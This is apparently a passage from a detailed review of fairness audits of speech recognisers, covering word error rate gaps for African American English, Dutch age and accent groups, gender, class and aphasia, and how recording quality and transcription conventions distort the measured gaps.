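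Akera and colleagues measured the effect of hours within a single language by fine-tuning Whisper on different amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Without fine-tuning, WER was 44.4%. One hour of speech raised it to 47.6%, though fewer letters were wrong, and 50 hours lowered it to 12.5%. After that, doubling the hours brought smaller and smaller gains:

| Hours of Kinyarwanda | WER before | WER after | Reduction |
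|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 13% |
| 100 to 200 | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7% |

All three reductions are smaller than the 16% that the line between languages predicts. Fine-tuning for a dialect is similar because the model has already learned a great deal from other speech. But before fine-tuning, Whisper usually handles an English dialect far better than it handled Kinyarwanda, so a dialect may not show the same large initial gain. Akera and colleagues also took their test recordings from the same clean collection as the training speech, which probably made the results better than they would be in ordinary use.

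Hours of speech are also a crude measure of coverage. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025) reports tests in three languages on accents missing from the training set. For the same total hours, more speakers gave lower error than more speech from each speaker. In Chinese, 10 minutes of speech from each of ten people was substantially more useful than 30 minutes from each of five, despite being 50 minutes less in total. Adding speech without enough different speakers helped with accents in the training set but not with others.

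Those hours must also include enough examples of each sound. *Hard to Be Heard* (2026) plots how accurately recognisers identified individual sounds in endangered languages, including Archi and Kina Rutul in the Caucasus, against how often each sound occurred in training. Most points followed an S-shaped curve, with poor recognition of rare sounds and a steep improvement once there were enough examples. One of the most common errors was to write an unusual sound as a similar but plainer one, such as a long "i" as a short one. For a dialect with a rare sound, recognition might therefore improve little with the first few hours of recordings and then a lot with the next few.

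### Which sounds and words go wrong

One of the most studied features of African American English is consonant cluster reduction, in which a speaker drops the last of two or more consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tess". Speakers of every variety of English do this, especially before another consonant, as in "first place", but how often they do it and in which words differs between varieties.

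A dropped consonant leaves a shorter word that is easier to confuse with others. Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, note that "test" without its final "t" is one sound away from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten". They took a recogniser trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and tested it on interviews recorded in 1968 and 1969 with 68 Black residents of Washington, D.C. Software identified the words in which speakers had dropped a final consonant or said "-in" for "-ing". After allowing for differences between speakers and between words, they found that dropped consonants raised the word error rate by about 3 percentage points, and "-in" raised it by 3 to 4 points.

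That is a small effect on a recogniser that was already doing badly. Mojarad and Tang found 12,734 errors on the words they studied, and the recogniser replaced the spoken word with one that differed by a single sound in only 7.9% of them. Adding a separate language model cut the errors on these words to 8,283 and the proportion of single-sound confusions to 3.3%. However, they trained the language model on transcripts of interviews from the same city, including the ones in the test, which gave it an advantage it would not have with new speakers. Most of the errors had other causes, which might include the age of the recordings and features of AAE that Mojarad and Tang did not count.

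Shifted vowels may have a larger effect. In the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of linked changes in the American South, "ride" sounds more like "rahd", and the vowels of "bait" and "bet" move towards each other's positions. Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, asked people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania to read the same two passages aloud. They then processed the recordings with DARLA, a tool that linguists use to analyse vowels. DARLA misidentified more vowels in the Tennessee recordings, and the researchers attributed 50.2% of its errors there to the shift.

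Since everyone read the same words, differences in grammar and vocabulary cannot explain that result. But DARLA is much less accurate than current recognisers. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*, a related paper, reports that DARLA's WER was 59.5% for Southern speakers and 47.2% for speakers of Midland English. A more accurate recogniser might use context to identify words despite the shifted vowels.

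Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, looked for similar effects in commercial products. In 2022 they tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on 16 people from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups, who read words from a list in the sentence "write ___ today". The average word error rate (WER) was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The recognisers wrote "cot" for "caught" when speakers pronounced the two vowels differently, a distinction many people in the western United States don't make. They also wrote "tess" for "test".

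Scott and colleagues conclude that differences in pronunciation are the main source of the bias. Because they used a word list, grammar cannot explain this gap. Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 comparison of matched phrases also ruled out grammar as the cause of the gap in five earlier systems. But AAE grammar cannot cause errors in a word list, so the list cannot show that pronunciation matters more than grammar in conversation. The counts are also small. For African American speakers, the three features that Scott and colleagues counted for each system coincided with 3 to 13 errors per system, under 1% of the total.

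Grammar and vocabulary also cause errors in ordinary speech. Martin and Tang, cited by Mojarad and Tang, found that recognisers made more errors around the "habitual be" of African American English, as in "he be working", which means that he usually works. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) reports a test of a large Whisper model on German dialects. The model wrongly transcribed 14% of the words that were identical in dialect and standard German, 25% of those that differed in pronunciation or word endings, and 63% of those that belonged only to the dialect.

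### Where group differences appear inside a network

Errors can arise in the encoder, if it fails to capture some speakers' sounds, or later, when the recogniser turns the encoder's descriptions into text. To tell these apart, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers they train on the internal descriptions from one layer of a network without changing the network. If a probe can predict some fact about the speech, that layer must contain information about it.

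Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, used 6,760 words from interviews with AAE speakers in Washington and Detroit to probe a small Whisper encoder and the encoder of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learned from untranscribed audiobooks. Probes trained to detect whether a speaker had dropped a final consonant were typically right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They trained other probes to distinguish "nt" from "nd" in words that had lost the final "t" or "d", using only the encoder's representation of the "n". On fully pronounced words from other speakers, these probes reached peak accuracies of around 93% to 95%.

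The encoders had therefore kept traces of the missing consonant. This suggests that some errors on reduced words arise later, when the recogniser turns the descriptions into text. But the same words could appear in both training and testing, so the probes may have partly learned to recognise whole words. The test also did not measure whether the recognisers got those words wrong.

For other groups, differences appear much earlier. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple recogniser on the output of each layer of several pre-trained encoders. They used two English speech collections labelled with speakers' backgrounds, with 1,038 and 593 speakers. Even the first layers gave slightly higher error for some groups. In the larger collection, children and non-native speakers fared worst, while the gap between women and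 men hardly changed from layer to layer.

The gaps widened in later layers as overall WER fell, partly because error rates cannot differ much between groups when the recogniser gets nearly every word wrong for everyone. Herron and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders on English recordings from Common Voice. This lowered overall WER but left the gaps about as large as before, even when they used a training method meant to reduce them. They conclude that pre-training establishes the differences and that fine-tuning does not easily remove them.

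One of Herron and colleagues' encoders was pre-trained only on French, and it also made more errors on non-native speakers of English. A shortage of non-native English in pre-training cannot explain this, because that encoder's pre-training data included no English. The researchers suspect that some groups' speech is inherently harder to model. The result is weaker evidence about children, because the French recordings may also have been mostly of adults.

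## What audits of error rates across groups have found

To audit a speech recogniser, researchers run it on recordings of people whose backgrounds they know and compare the groups' word error rates (WERs). They need only the recogniser's output, so outsiders can audit a commercial product whose training set is secret. Audits can therefore measure the gap between groups, but they give only indirect evidence about its cause.

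### Five commercial systems in 2020

The best-known audit is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The products it tested are now several years out of date, but later researchers still build on its method and argument.

The recordings came from two sets of interviews by linguists. The Corpus of Regional African American Language contains interviews with Black residents of Washington, D.C.; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, North Carolina, a rural and almost entirely African American community. Voices of California contains interviews with people in Sacramento and in Humboldt County, a mostly white rural area. Koenecke and colleagues used only the non-Hispanic white speakers from California.

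The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, then selected snippets so that the Black and white groups were alike in age, gender and snippet length. This left 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, or 19.8 hours in total. They also edited the human transcripts so that spelling differences would not count as errors, for example changing "aks" to "ask" because none of the recognisers outputs "aks".

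The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser was the most accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's the least, at 45% and 23%. The relative difference was greater among the worst transcripts. A WER above 50% could make a transcript useless, and 23% of the Black speakers' snippets exceeded that level, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' snippets. That is a ratio of 14, compared with 1.8 for the average WERs.

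WER also varied widely among the Black speakers. To find out why, a linguist counted features of African American English (AAE) in 50 snippets from each of the three eastern sites. Dialect density is the number of these features divided by the number of words. One 13-word sentence from Princeville that ended "it done changed name" had five features, including "done" for a completed action and a missing plural "-s", so its density was 5/13, or 0.38.

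| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, D.C. | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 18% | not measured |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 15% | not measured |

Black speakers in Rochester, who used few features of African American English (AAE), had a median word error rate only two percentage points above that of white speakers in Sacramento. This suggests that the recognisers had trouble with AAE, which some Black Americans use more than others. The error rate also rose with the density of AAE features in individual snippets. But the sites differed in other ways too. Princeville is rural, and its interviewers used cassette tape. Koenecke and colleagues also caution that they had too few speakers at each site to generalise about the locations.

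### Tracing the gap to the acoustic models

Speech recognisers at the time generally had separate acoustic and language models. Koenecke and colleagues could not inspect either, so they looked for indirect ways to tell which was causing the gap.

"Racial disparities in automated speech recognition" first examined whether vocabulary explained the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers, because these recognisers cannot write a word that is missing from their word lists. For each system, the study collected every word it had written anywhere in the test. Google's system had written 8,852 different words, which covered 98.7% of what the Black speakers said and 98.6% of what the white speakers said. The other four systems gave similar results, so missing words could not explain the gap.

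They then considered how well a language model could predict each group's sentences. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that the model considers plausible at each point. For a text of N words, x₁ to x_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1 / (N − 1)) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs from the second word to the last, and P is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the ones before it. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

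The companies' language models were not public, so Koenecke and colleagues used three that were:

| Language model | Perplexity, Black speakers | Perplexity, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 |

All three language models predicted the Black speakers' words better, even though they assigned lower probability to African American English (AAE) grammar. AAE speakers can leave out a form of "be", as in "he a pastor". GPT-2 gave that phrase a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". The perplexity of "where they from" was 570, compared with 20 when "are" was included. In another example, the two perplexities were much closer, at 54 and 51.

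Koenecke and colleagues think the Black speakers' average was lower partly because they used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280), which makes the next word easier to guess. AAE grammar was also too rare to raise the average much. The snippets the linguist coded had about one AAE grammatical feature for every 94 words, and seven times as many pronunciation features.

Low average perplexity makes it unlikely that language models caused most of the gap. A language model could still cause errors on phrases it rates as improbable, for example by turning "he a pastor" into "he's a pastor". The companies' own models may also have differed from the public ones.

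In the last test, Koenecke and colleagues held the words constant by using 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said.

| Recogniser | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | WER ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 2.3 |
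| Google | 17% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 1.9 |

Neither grammar nor vocabulary can explain the gap on these phrases, because the words were the same. Differences in sound alone were enough to produce a large gap. Koenecke and colleagues describe it as equally large as the gap on the full snippets, which is true of the ratio between the error rates, but the absolute gap was smaller, averaging about 10 percentage points compared with 16. The absolute gap may have been larger on the full snippets because of grammar, or because the longer snippets contained harder words.

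Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were mainly responsible for the gap, and that the "likely cause" was too little audio from Black speakers in the training sets. They had no direct evidence of this shortage because they never saw the companies' training sets. Too little African American English (AAE) speech would produce the results they found, but so might differences in recording conditions or an acoustic model too small to learn several varieties of English well. Testing the explanation would require retraining a recogniser with more AAE speech and measuring the gap again.

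*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, gives the same explanation more confidently, calling the composition of the training data "the primary cause" of differences in error rates by dialect, gender and age.

### Four ethnic groups from one region

The white speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' study lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents could have caused some of the gap in error rates. The researchers doubted this because word error rate rose with dialect density and was similar at the two very different Californian sites, but they called for comparisons within a single region.

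In a talk called *Uneven success*, Wassink (2021) reported how Microsoft's recogniser performed on recordings of 16 long-term residents of Washington State, held by linguists at the University of Washington. The speakers talked freely, played word games and read a fable aloud. The recogniser made 1.6 errors per 100 words for white speakers, 3.6 for African Americans, 6.3 for members of the Yakama Nation (a Native American people) and 6.6 for ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers. Wassink listed only the Yakama and ChicanX groups as differing significantly from the white group. There were only three African American speakers, so a real difference for that group could easily have failed to reach significance.

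*Uneven success* (Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew, 2022) links 20% of the errors to pronunciation features that vary between social groups. The rest had another source or involved pronunciation features that the researchers did not track.

Scott and colleagues used the same collection for their 2022 word-list test, with two men and two women from each group.

| Recogniser | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
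|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

All the speakers in this audit came from one region and were recorded in similar conditions, which largely answers the regional objection. African American speakers still had a higher average WER than white speakers. The gap was much smaller than in Koenecke and colleagues' audit, but the two are hardly comparable because this audit used words read from a list and theirs used conversation. IBM's recogniser had no gap between these two groups, and its WER was highest for ChicanX speakers, whom Koenecke and colleagues did not test.

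With only four speakers in each group, one person can make a large difference. If one African American speaker had a WER 20 points higher than the other three, the group's average would rise by 5 points, which is the whole gap. On average, white speakers dropped final consonants slightly more often than African American speakers (8.75 times against 8) and kept the vowels of "cot" and "caught" distinct almost as often (4 times against 4.33). Differences in how often people used these two pronunciation features therefore can't explain much of the gap.

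Scott and colleagues attribute the gaps to a lack of dialect variety in the training sets, because similar patterns appeared in products from four companies. But the patterns could also be similar because the companies use similar network designs, or because some ways of speaking are harder for any recogniser.

In an earlier thesis on the same data, *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors from Major Commercial Automatic Speech Recognition*, Scott (2023) argued that a training set that matched the American population would still leave a gap, because recognisers do better on groups with more training speech. About 77% of the speech would come from white speakers and 13% from Black speakers. If WER varied with the amount of training speech as Radford and colleagues found across languages, it would be about 1.6 times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. The real ratio would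 probably be lower, because varieties of English share so much. Scott also noted that collecting equal amounts of speech would demand far more from each member of a small community, and recommended building knowledge of dialect sounds into recognisers instead of relying on more data alone.

### Dutch speakers by age, region and native language

Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, audited a Dutch recogniser they had trained themselves, so they knew whose speech was in the training set. It contained 483 hours of speech from 1,185 women and 1,678 men in the Netherlands, aged 18 to 65. The recogniser had separate acoustic and language models, like the commercial products Koenecke and colleagues tested.

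The test speakers came from another collection, called Jasmin, and both read aloud and talked to a machine.

| Group | WER, reading | WER, talking to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Native teenagers (12–16) | 18.4% | 35.3% |
| Native older adults (65 and over) | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Native children (7–11) | 35.3% | 43.4% |
| Non-native children (7–16) | 55.1% | 61.6% |
| Non-native adults (18–60) | 56.9% | 61.3% |

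The training set had almost no speech from any of these five groups, yet their WERs for read speech ranged from 18% to 57%. Teenagers had the lowest WER, probably because their voices are similar to those of the adults in the training set. Children have shorter vocal tracts and less regular pronunciation, so their speech differs more from adults' speech. A group that is almost absent from the training set can still have a fairly low WER if its members speak much like the people in it.

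Accent made a similar difference. Flemish, the Dutch spoken in northern Belgium, was also absent from the training set, and Flemish teenagers had a WER of 40.5% for reading, compared with 17% to 23% for teenagers from the four Dutch regions. But Flemish older adults had a lower WER (29.9%) than older adults from the southern Netherlands (35.7%), while those from the north had a WER of only 17%. Feng and colleagues suggest that older Dutch people have stronger regional accents than the young, and they found that the recogniser often missed a southern version of the "g" sound.

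Error rates were hardly lower for non-native adults who knew more Dutch. Average WER for read speech was 57.2% at the lowest of three proficiency levels and 57.0% at the highest, perhaps because courses at these levels teach vocabulary and grammar more than pronunciation. Inconsistent human transcription may have widened the gap between non-native adults and children. One of the researchers noticed that transcribers tended to correct children's slips but wrote down those of non-native adults as spoken, including false starts.

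Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, used the same collection to test nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and three they trained themselves. Among native Dutch speakers, the systems overall did best on teenagers, then older adults, then children, the same order as five years earlier. All 12 systems did significantly worse on non-native speakers. The largest gap between native and non-native speakers was 41.4 points, and the largest between age groups was 16.1 points. Regional accent mattered mainly for older adults, and those from the southern Netherlands again had the highest WER.

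The gap for non-native speakers was consistently smaller in Flanders. Non-native speakers there had word error rates about 6 to 15 points lower than those in the Netherlands at similar proficiency levels. Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences in the individual speakers, in sentence length or in what people said explain this. Error rates can therefore vary widely between groups labelled "non-native", even with the same recogniser.

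Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training data must represent variation by age, gender and region well, because those factors mattered less than non-native speech. They infer the contents of a training set from a small gap in error rates, as Koenecke and colleagues did from a large one. Feng and colleagues' results for teenagers are a counterexample, since teenagers had a low WER despite being absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues list the training data as known for only four of the 12 systems.

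Zhang and colleagues trained one of those four on 690 hours of Dutch and Flemish speech, including conversations, lectures and broadcasts. It performed about as well as a large Whisper model trained on nearly 1,000 times as much speech, in many languages. NVIDIA's Dutch recogniser was one of the two worst. It had nearly as much training speech as Zhang and colleagues' recogniser, 621 hours, but 547 of those hours were audiobooks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data, because Zhang and colleagues' recogniser took its sound features from a network already trained on speech in many languages.

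One audit of speech recognition on Dutch and Flemish recordings included a man with severe dysarthria, an impairment of the muscles used for speech. Google's Chirp 2, the most accurate system on the other recordings, was the least accurate on his speech and hallucinated heavily. Even the best system for his speech had a word error rate above 75%. One speaker can't represent everyone with dysarthria, but his results show that a system with a good average can fail badly for an individual speaker.

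The results also depended on when and how the researchers ran the systems. Microsoft's Dutch recogniser got worse between June 2024 and July 2025 in 19 of 20 comparisons across five speaker groups and four kinds of speech. The gap in WER between non-native adults and native teenagers narrowed on three of the four kinds, but on two of these it narrowed only because WER rose for both groups and rose more for the teenagers.

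An earlier team found word error rates (WERs) of 13.3% to 20.5% for a large Whisper model on the Jasmin recordings, whereas Zhang and colleagues got 23.0% to 37.4%. The earlier team gave Whisper recordings several minutes long, while Zhang and colleagues gave it one utterance at a time. When Zhang and colleagues joined the utterances, WER fell by an average of 12.2 percentage points, probably because Whisper could use more context. That drop is larger than many gaps between groups that auditors report.

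### Women and men

Several audits found a lower WER for women than for men, even though women often supply less of the training speech, as in the French broadcasts and the Finnish parliament. In Koenecke and colleagues' audit, the average WER was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, and 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The Black men had a higher dialect density than the Black women (0.13 against 0.096). Koenecke and colleagues suggest, citing earlier research, that men speak more informally in conversation, with shorter pronunciations and more hesitations.

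Feng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Men were 59% of the speakers in their training set, but women and girls had the lower WER in eight of ten comparisons by age, native language and speaking style. On separate recordings of telephone conversations, WER was 17.9% for women and 23.2% for men. On broadcast news, where people speak more formally, it was 5.5% for women and 5.4% for men. Garnerin and colleagues also found no significant gap in prepared French speech, but their recogniser did worse on women's spontaneous speech than on men's.

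Zhang and colleagues found gaps of up to 11.7 points between women and men, but only one was statistically significant, and they call that one negligible. Dividing speakers by age, country and gender left many of the groups small, so the audit could have missed moderate differences.

### Social class

Few speech collections record their speakers' income, education or occupation. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) therefore used 19 television series and films, whose characters usually belong to a recognisable class. They labelled each title by the class, race and region of its main characters. The American titles ranged from *The Wire* to *Sex and the City*, and the British and Irish ones ranged from *Trainspotting* to *The Crown*.

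One audit used three recognisers, wav2vec 2.0, XLS-R and a medium-sized Whisper, to transcribe the soundtracks of series, and compared the output with the subtitles. Among the American series, the word error rate was generally lower for those with higher-class characters and for those with mostly white characters. The trend was strongest for wav2vec 2.0.

Cercas Curry and colleagues also measured perplexity, using newer language models than Koenecke and colleagues did. For American series with Black characters, perplexity averaged 329 for the lower class and 260 for the middle and upper classes. For series with white characters, it averaged 275 for the lower class, 229 for the middle class and 302 for the upper class. Black characters' lines thus had higher perplexity than those of white characters of a similar class, except for upper-class white characters. Koenecke and colleagues had found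 the opposite pattern in interviews, where Black speakers' words had lower perplexity. However, the series' lines were scripted, and the writers may have exaggerated slang to make a character's background clear.

The evidence on class is weaker than the evidence on race or age. The researchers could not match lines to characters, so they calculated one WER for each episode or film, which included lines spoken by characters from other classes. Subtitles often shorten what people say, so a correct transcript can look wrong when compared with them. Some categories depended on very few productions. *Arrested Development* was the only American series about upper-class white characters, and *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* was the only one about middle- and upper-class Black characters. A difference between those categories could come from the music, background noise or pace of the two comedies.

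*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) audits recognisers that output individual speech sounds instead of words. It uses four collections of real speech but compares groups only within each collection, because differences between the collections may affect error rates more than the speakers' backgrounds do.

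## How the source of test recordings changes the measured gap

Audits of speech recognition for AAE often compare recordings that different teams made in different places with different equipment. If one group's recordings are noisier, the recogniser makes more errors on them, and those errors become part of the measured gap between the groups. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, call this "confounding by provenance".

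Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser has a WER of 10% on digital recordings and 25% on tape, whoever is speaking. If 80% of one group's speech is on tape and all of the other group's is digital, the first group's WER is 22% and the second's is 10%. The audit would report a 12-point gap, although the recogniser is equally accurate for both groups on the same kind of recording.

### The recordings in CORAAL

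The Black speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' audit, and in many later ones, come from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). It has over 220 interviews with people born between 1888 and 2005, according to its publisher, the Online Resources for African American Language project (ORAAL). CORAAL combines separate collections, most of which linguists recorded for their own studies. In the *CORAAL User Guide*, Kendall and Farrington (2018) date one set of Washington interviews to 1968 and another to 2016. A North Carolina team recorded the Princeville interviews between August 2003 and June 2004.

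The 1968 Washington interviews and the Princeville interviews are on tape, and the rest are digital. On the Lower East Side of New York City, however, the interviewees had no microphone of their own. Li and colleagues ran the second large version of Whisper on whole interviews from each site, including the interviewers' speech:

| Site | Recording | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester, New York | digital | 13.7% |
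| Valdosta, Georgia | digital | 19.1% |
| Washington, 2016 | digital | 19.8% |
| Atlanta, Georgia | digital | 21.1% |
| Washington, 1968 | tape | 22.1% |
| Lower East Side, New York City | digital, no microphone for the interviewee | 26.6% |
| Princeville, North Carolina | tape | 33.2% |

Li and colleagues first list three of these figures under the wrong sites, giving Rochester 33.16% and Princeville 26.55%. In the next sentence, they assign 33.16% to Princeville and 26.55% to the Lower East Side, which leaves 13.67% for Rochester. These later assignments also match the order of the sites in their description of the data.

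OpenAI had reported a single WER of 19.6% for the whole corpus, but WER varied by almost 20 points between sites. It was highest at the two sites recorded on tape and at the Lower East Side, where there was no microphone for the interviewee. But the two sets of Washington interviews differed by only 2.3 points, although one was taped 48 years before the other was recorded. The Lower East Side recordings, though digital, had a higher WER than the 1968 tapes. Microphone placement may therefore matter as much as whether the recorder was digital.

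### Princeville on tape and on film

Li and colleagues also cut the interviews into short clips that contained only the interviewee, with no overlapping or unintelligible speech. On these clips, Whisper's WER was 56% for Princeville and 25% to 27% for the two Georgia sites, which are also in the South. Either the recordings or the way people in Princeville speak could explain the difference.

To separate the two, Li and colleagues used *This Side of the River*, a documentary filmed with professional digital equipment in which Princeville residents talk about everyday topics in similar interviews. On 316 utterances by Black residents in the film, Whisper had a WER of 29.31%, close to its results for Georgia. This suggests that poor recording quality caused much of Princeville's unusually high WER.

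The film may have a lower WER than a better recording of the same interviews would, for reasons other than sound quality. Its editors chose which people and remarks to keep, and probably preferred those that viewers could follow easily. People may also speak more formally on camera. The film is on YouTube, so it may have been among the web audio in Whisper's training set. Li and colleagues describe their evidence on recording quality as preliminary.

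They also found that Princeville's language differs from that of the other sites. They trained a small language model on each site's transcripts to predict the next letter, then tested it on the other sites' transcripts. Perplexity on Princeville's transcripts ranged from 9.0 to 13.8, depending on which site's transcripts the model was trained on. It ranged from 8.0 to 9.1 on Atlanta's and from 7.0 to 7.9 on Rochester's. The models used only transcripts, so tape noise could not have affected them directly. Because Princeville has both poor recordings and unusual language, comparing it with other sites cannot isolate the effect of either.

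The measured gap also depends on clip length. Princeville's WER was 12 to 14 points above the Georgia sites' on whole interviews, but about 30 points above on short clips. Whisper had also done better on longer recordings in the Dutch tests, and the extra context may help most when the sound is unclear. The whole interviews also include the interviewers' speech, which may have been easier to transcribe.

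### Fine-tuning on one source

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Whisper on half of the CORAAL clips. Average WER fell from 34.35% to 27.15% on held-out CORAAL clips but rose from 29.31% to 82.07% on the documentary.

Fine-tuning improved the model's recognition of AAE on CORAAL but made it far worse on recordings from outside CORAAL, even though the AAE speakers came from one of the towns in its training data. A researcher who tested only on CORAAL would have missed the decline. The model had apparently adapted to something specific to CORAAL, such as its transcription style or the way the researchers cut the clips. Li and colleagues had expected an improvement and do not explain the result. They kept the encoder fixed, so the decline must have come from changes to the decoder.

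The improvement on CORAAL may partly reflect the source of the test recordings. Li and colleagues split the corpus by utterance, so the same person could be in both the training and test clips, and the model could have adapted to individual voices.

### How much of the 2020 gap tape could explain

Koenecke and colleagues reported that the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette, while all their other recordings were digital. They thought this difference was unlikely to affect their main results. Li and colleagues' findings make that harder to assume for Princeville, but only 21 of the 73 Black speakers came from there. Another 39 came from Washington, where the interviews dated from 2016 and the median WER was 31%, compared with 15% and 18% at the two sites with white speakers.

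By a rough calculation, tape could account for about a fifth of the gap. Weighting each site's median error rate by its number of speakers gives an average of 31% for Black speakers and 16% for white speakers. Leaving out Princeville lowers the average for Black speakers to 28% and the gap from about 15 percentage points to 12. This estimate of tape's effect is probably too high, because the Princeville speakers also used the most features of AAE, so leaving them out removes some of the effect of dialect as well.

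Two digital collections can still differ in microphones, rooms and interviewers, as the Lower East Side recordings show. Human transcribers marked some speech as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL snippets and 11% of the snippets from the Californian collection of white speakers, which may mean the CORAAL recordings were slightly less clear. Koenecke and colleagues had left out interviews with poor sound, and removing the snippets with questionable content barely changed their results.

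The comparison of identical phrases does not show whether a difference in sound comes from the speaker's pronunciation or from the microphone, because the recordings still came from two different collections.

Scott and colleagues' word-list test is better on this point because recording conditions were similar for everyone. However, they measured the 5-point gap between African American and white speakers using only four people per group.

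### Reading aloud and conversation

The size of a gap can also depend on whether people read aloud or talk freely. In Feng and colleagues' Dutch audit, non-native adults had a WER 38.5 points higher than native teenagers when reading, but only 26 points higher when talking to a machine. The gap was smaller when they talked to a machine because the teenagers' WER nearly doubled, while the adults' was already so high that it rose only slightly. In the French broadcasts, by contrast, the gap between women and men was much larger in spontaneous speech.

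When AAE speakers read aloud, they use the text's grammar instead of their own, and they may pronounce words more carefully. A gap in read speech is therefore good evidence about pronunciation, but it may understate the gap in conversation. The best way to measure the difference is to record the same people reading and talking. CORAAL makes this possible for Washington, where, according to ORAAL, participants in the 2016 interviews also read a short standard passage aloud.

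### How transcribers write dialect

WER compares the recogniser's output with a human transcript, so it also depends on how the transcriber chose to write the speech down. Suppose someone says "he a pastor" and the recogniser outputs "he's a pastor". The WER is 33% if the transcriber kept the original grammar, but 0% if the transcriber "corrected" it to "he's a pastor". When a speaker of mainstream US English says "he's a pastor", the transcript is the same under either convention, so the choice of convention can change one group's WER without changing the other's.

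In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, recognisers' WER on 10 hours of CORAAL rose or fell by 5% depending on which of four human transcripts served as the reference. Of the sources of disagreement tested, the most common was whether to include fillers, false starts and repetitions, followed by AAE grammar. One transcript came from linguists who knew AAE well, and two came from the transcription company Rev. In its style guide, Rev asks transcribers to follow English grammar conventions but also to preserve what the speaker said, and these instructions can conflict for AAE. Rev's own recogniser was trained on its transcribers' work, and its output was closest to their transcripts.

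Conventions for preparing transcripts also affect the results for people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage that often leads to false starts and repetitions. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services on recorded interviews with aphasia patients and a control group. On the patients' speech, Whisper had a lower WER than Amazon's service when the researchers made only minimal changes to the transcripts before scoring, but a higher WER when they removed fillers, word fragments and repetitions.

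Choi, Teleki and colleagues report in *Beyond Single Ground Truth* that the WER of the same output ranged from 9.81% to 17.38%, depending on which of three professional transcription conventions was used. They propose publishing the whole range, and argue that scoring people with aphasia only against cleaned-up transcripts is unjust because their hesitations can carry meaning. Mei and colleagues asked patients which they preferred, and all six who answered chose the version without fillers, fragments or repetitions, though some saw a use for fuller transcripts in speech therapy. Six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, but their answers suggest that the right reference depends on what the transcript is for.

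Automatically generated references cause a related problem. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* used software to convert written transcripts into standard pronunciations and treated these as the correct answers. A recogniser that accurately transcribed a dialect pronunciation could therefore be marked wrong.

### Groups that differ in several ways at once

Using a single collection avoids some of these problems, but not if the groups within it differ in more than one respect. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* with Fair-Speech, a collection of 56 hours of smart-speaker commands. Its 593 paid participants chose their own words and reported their gender, age, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background.

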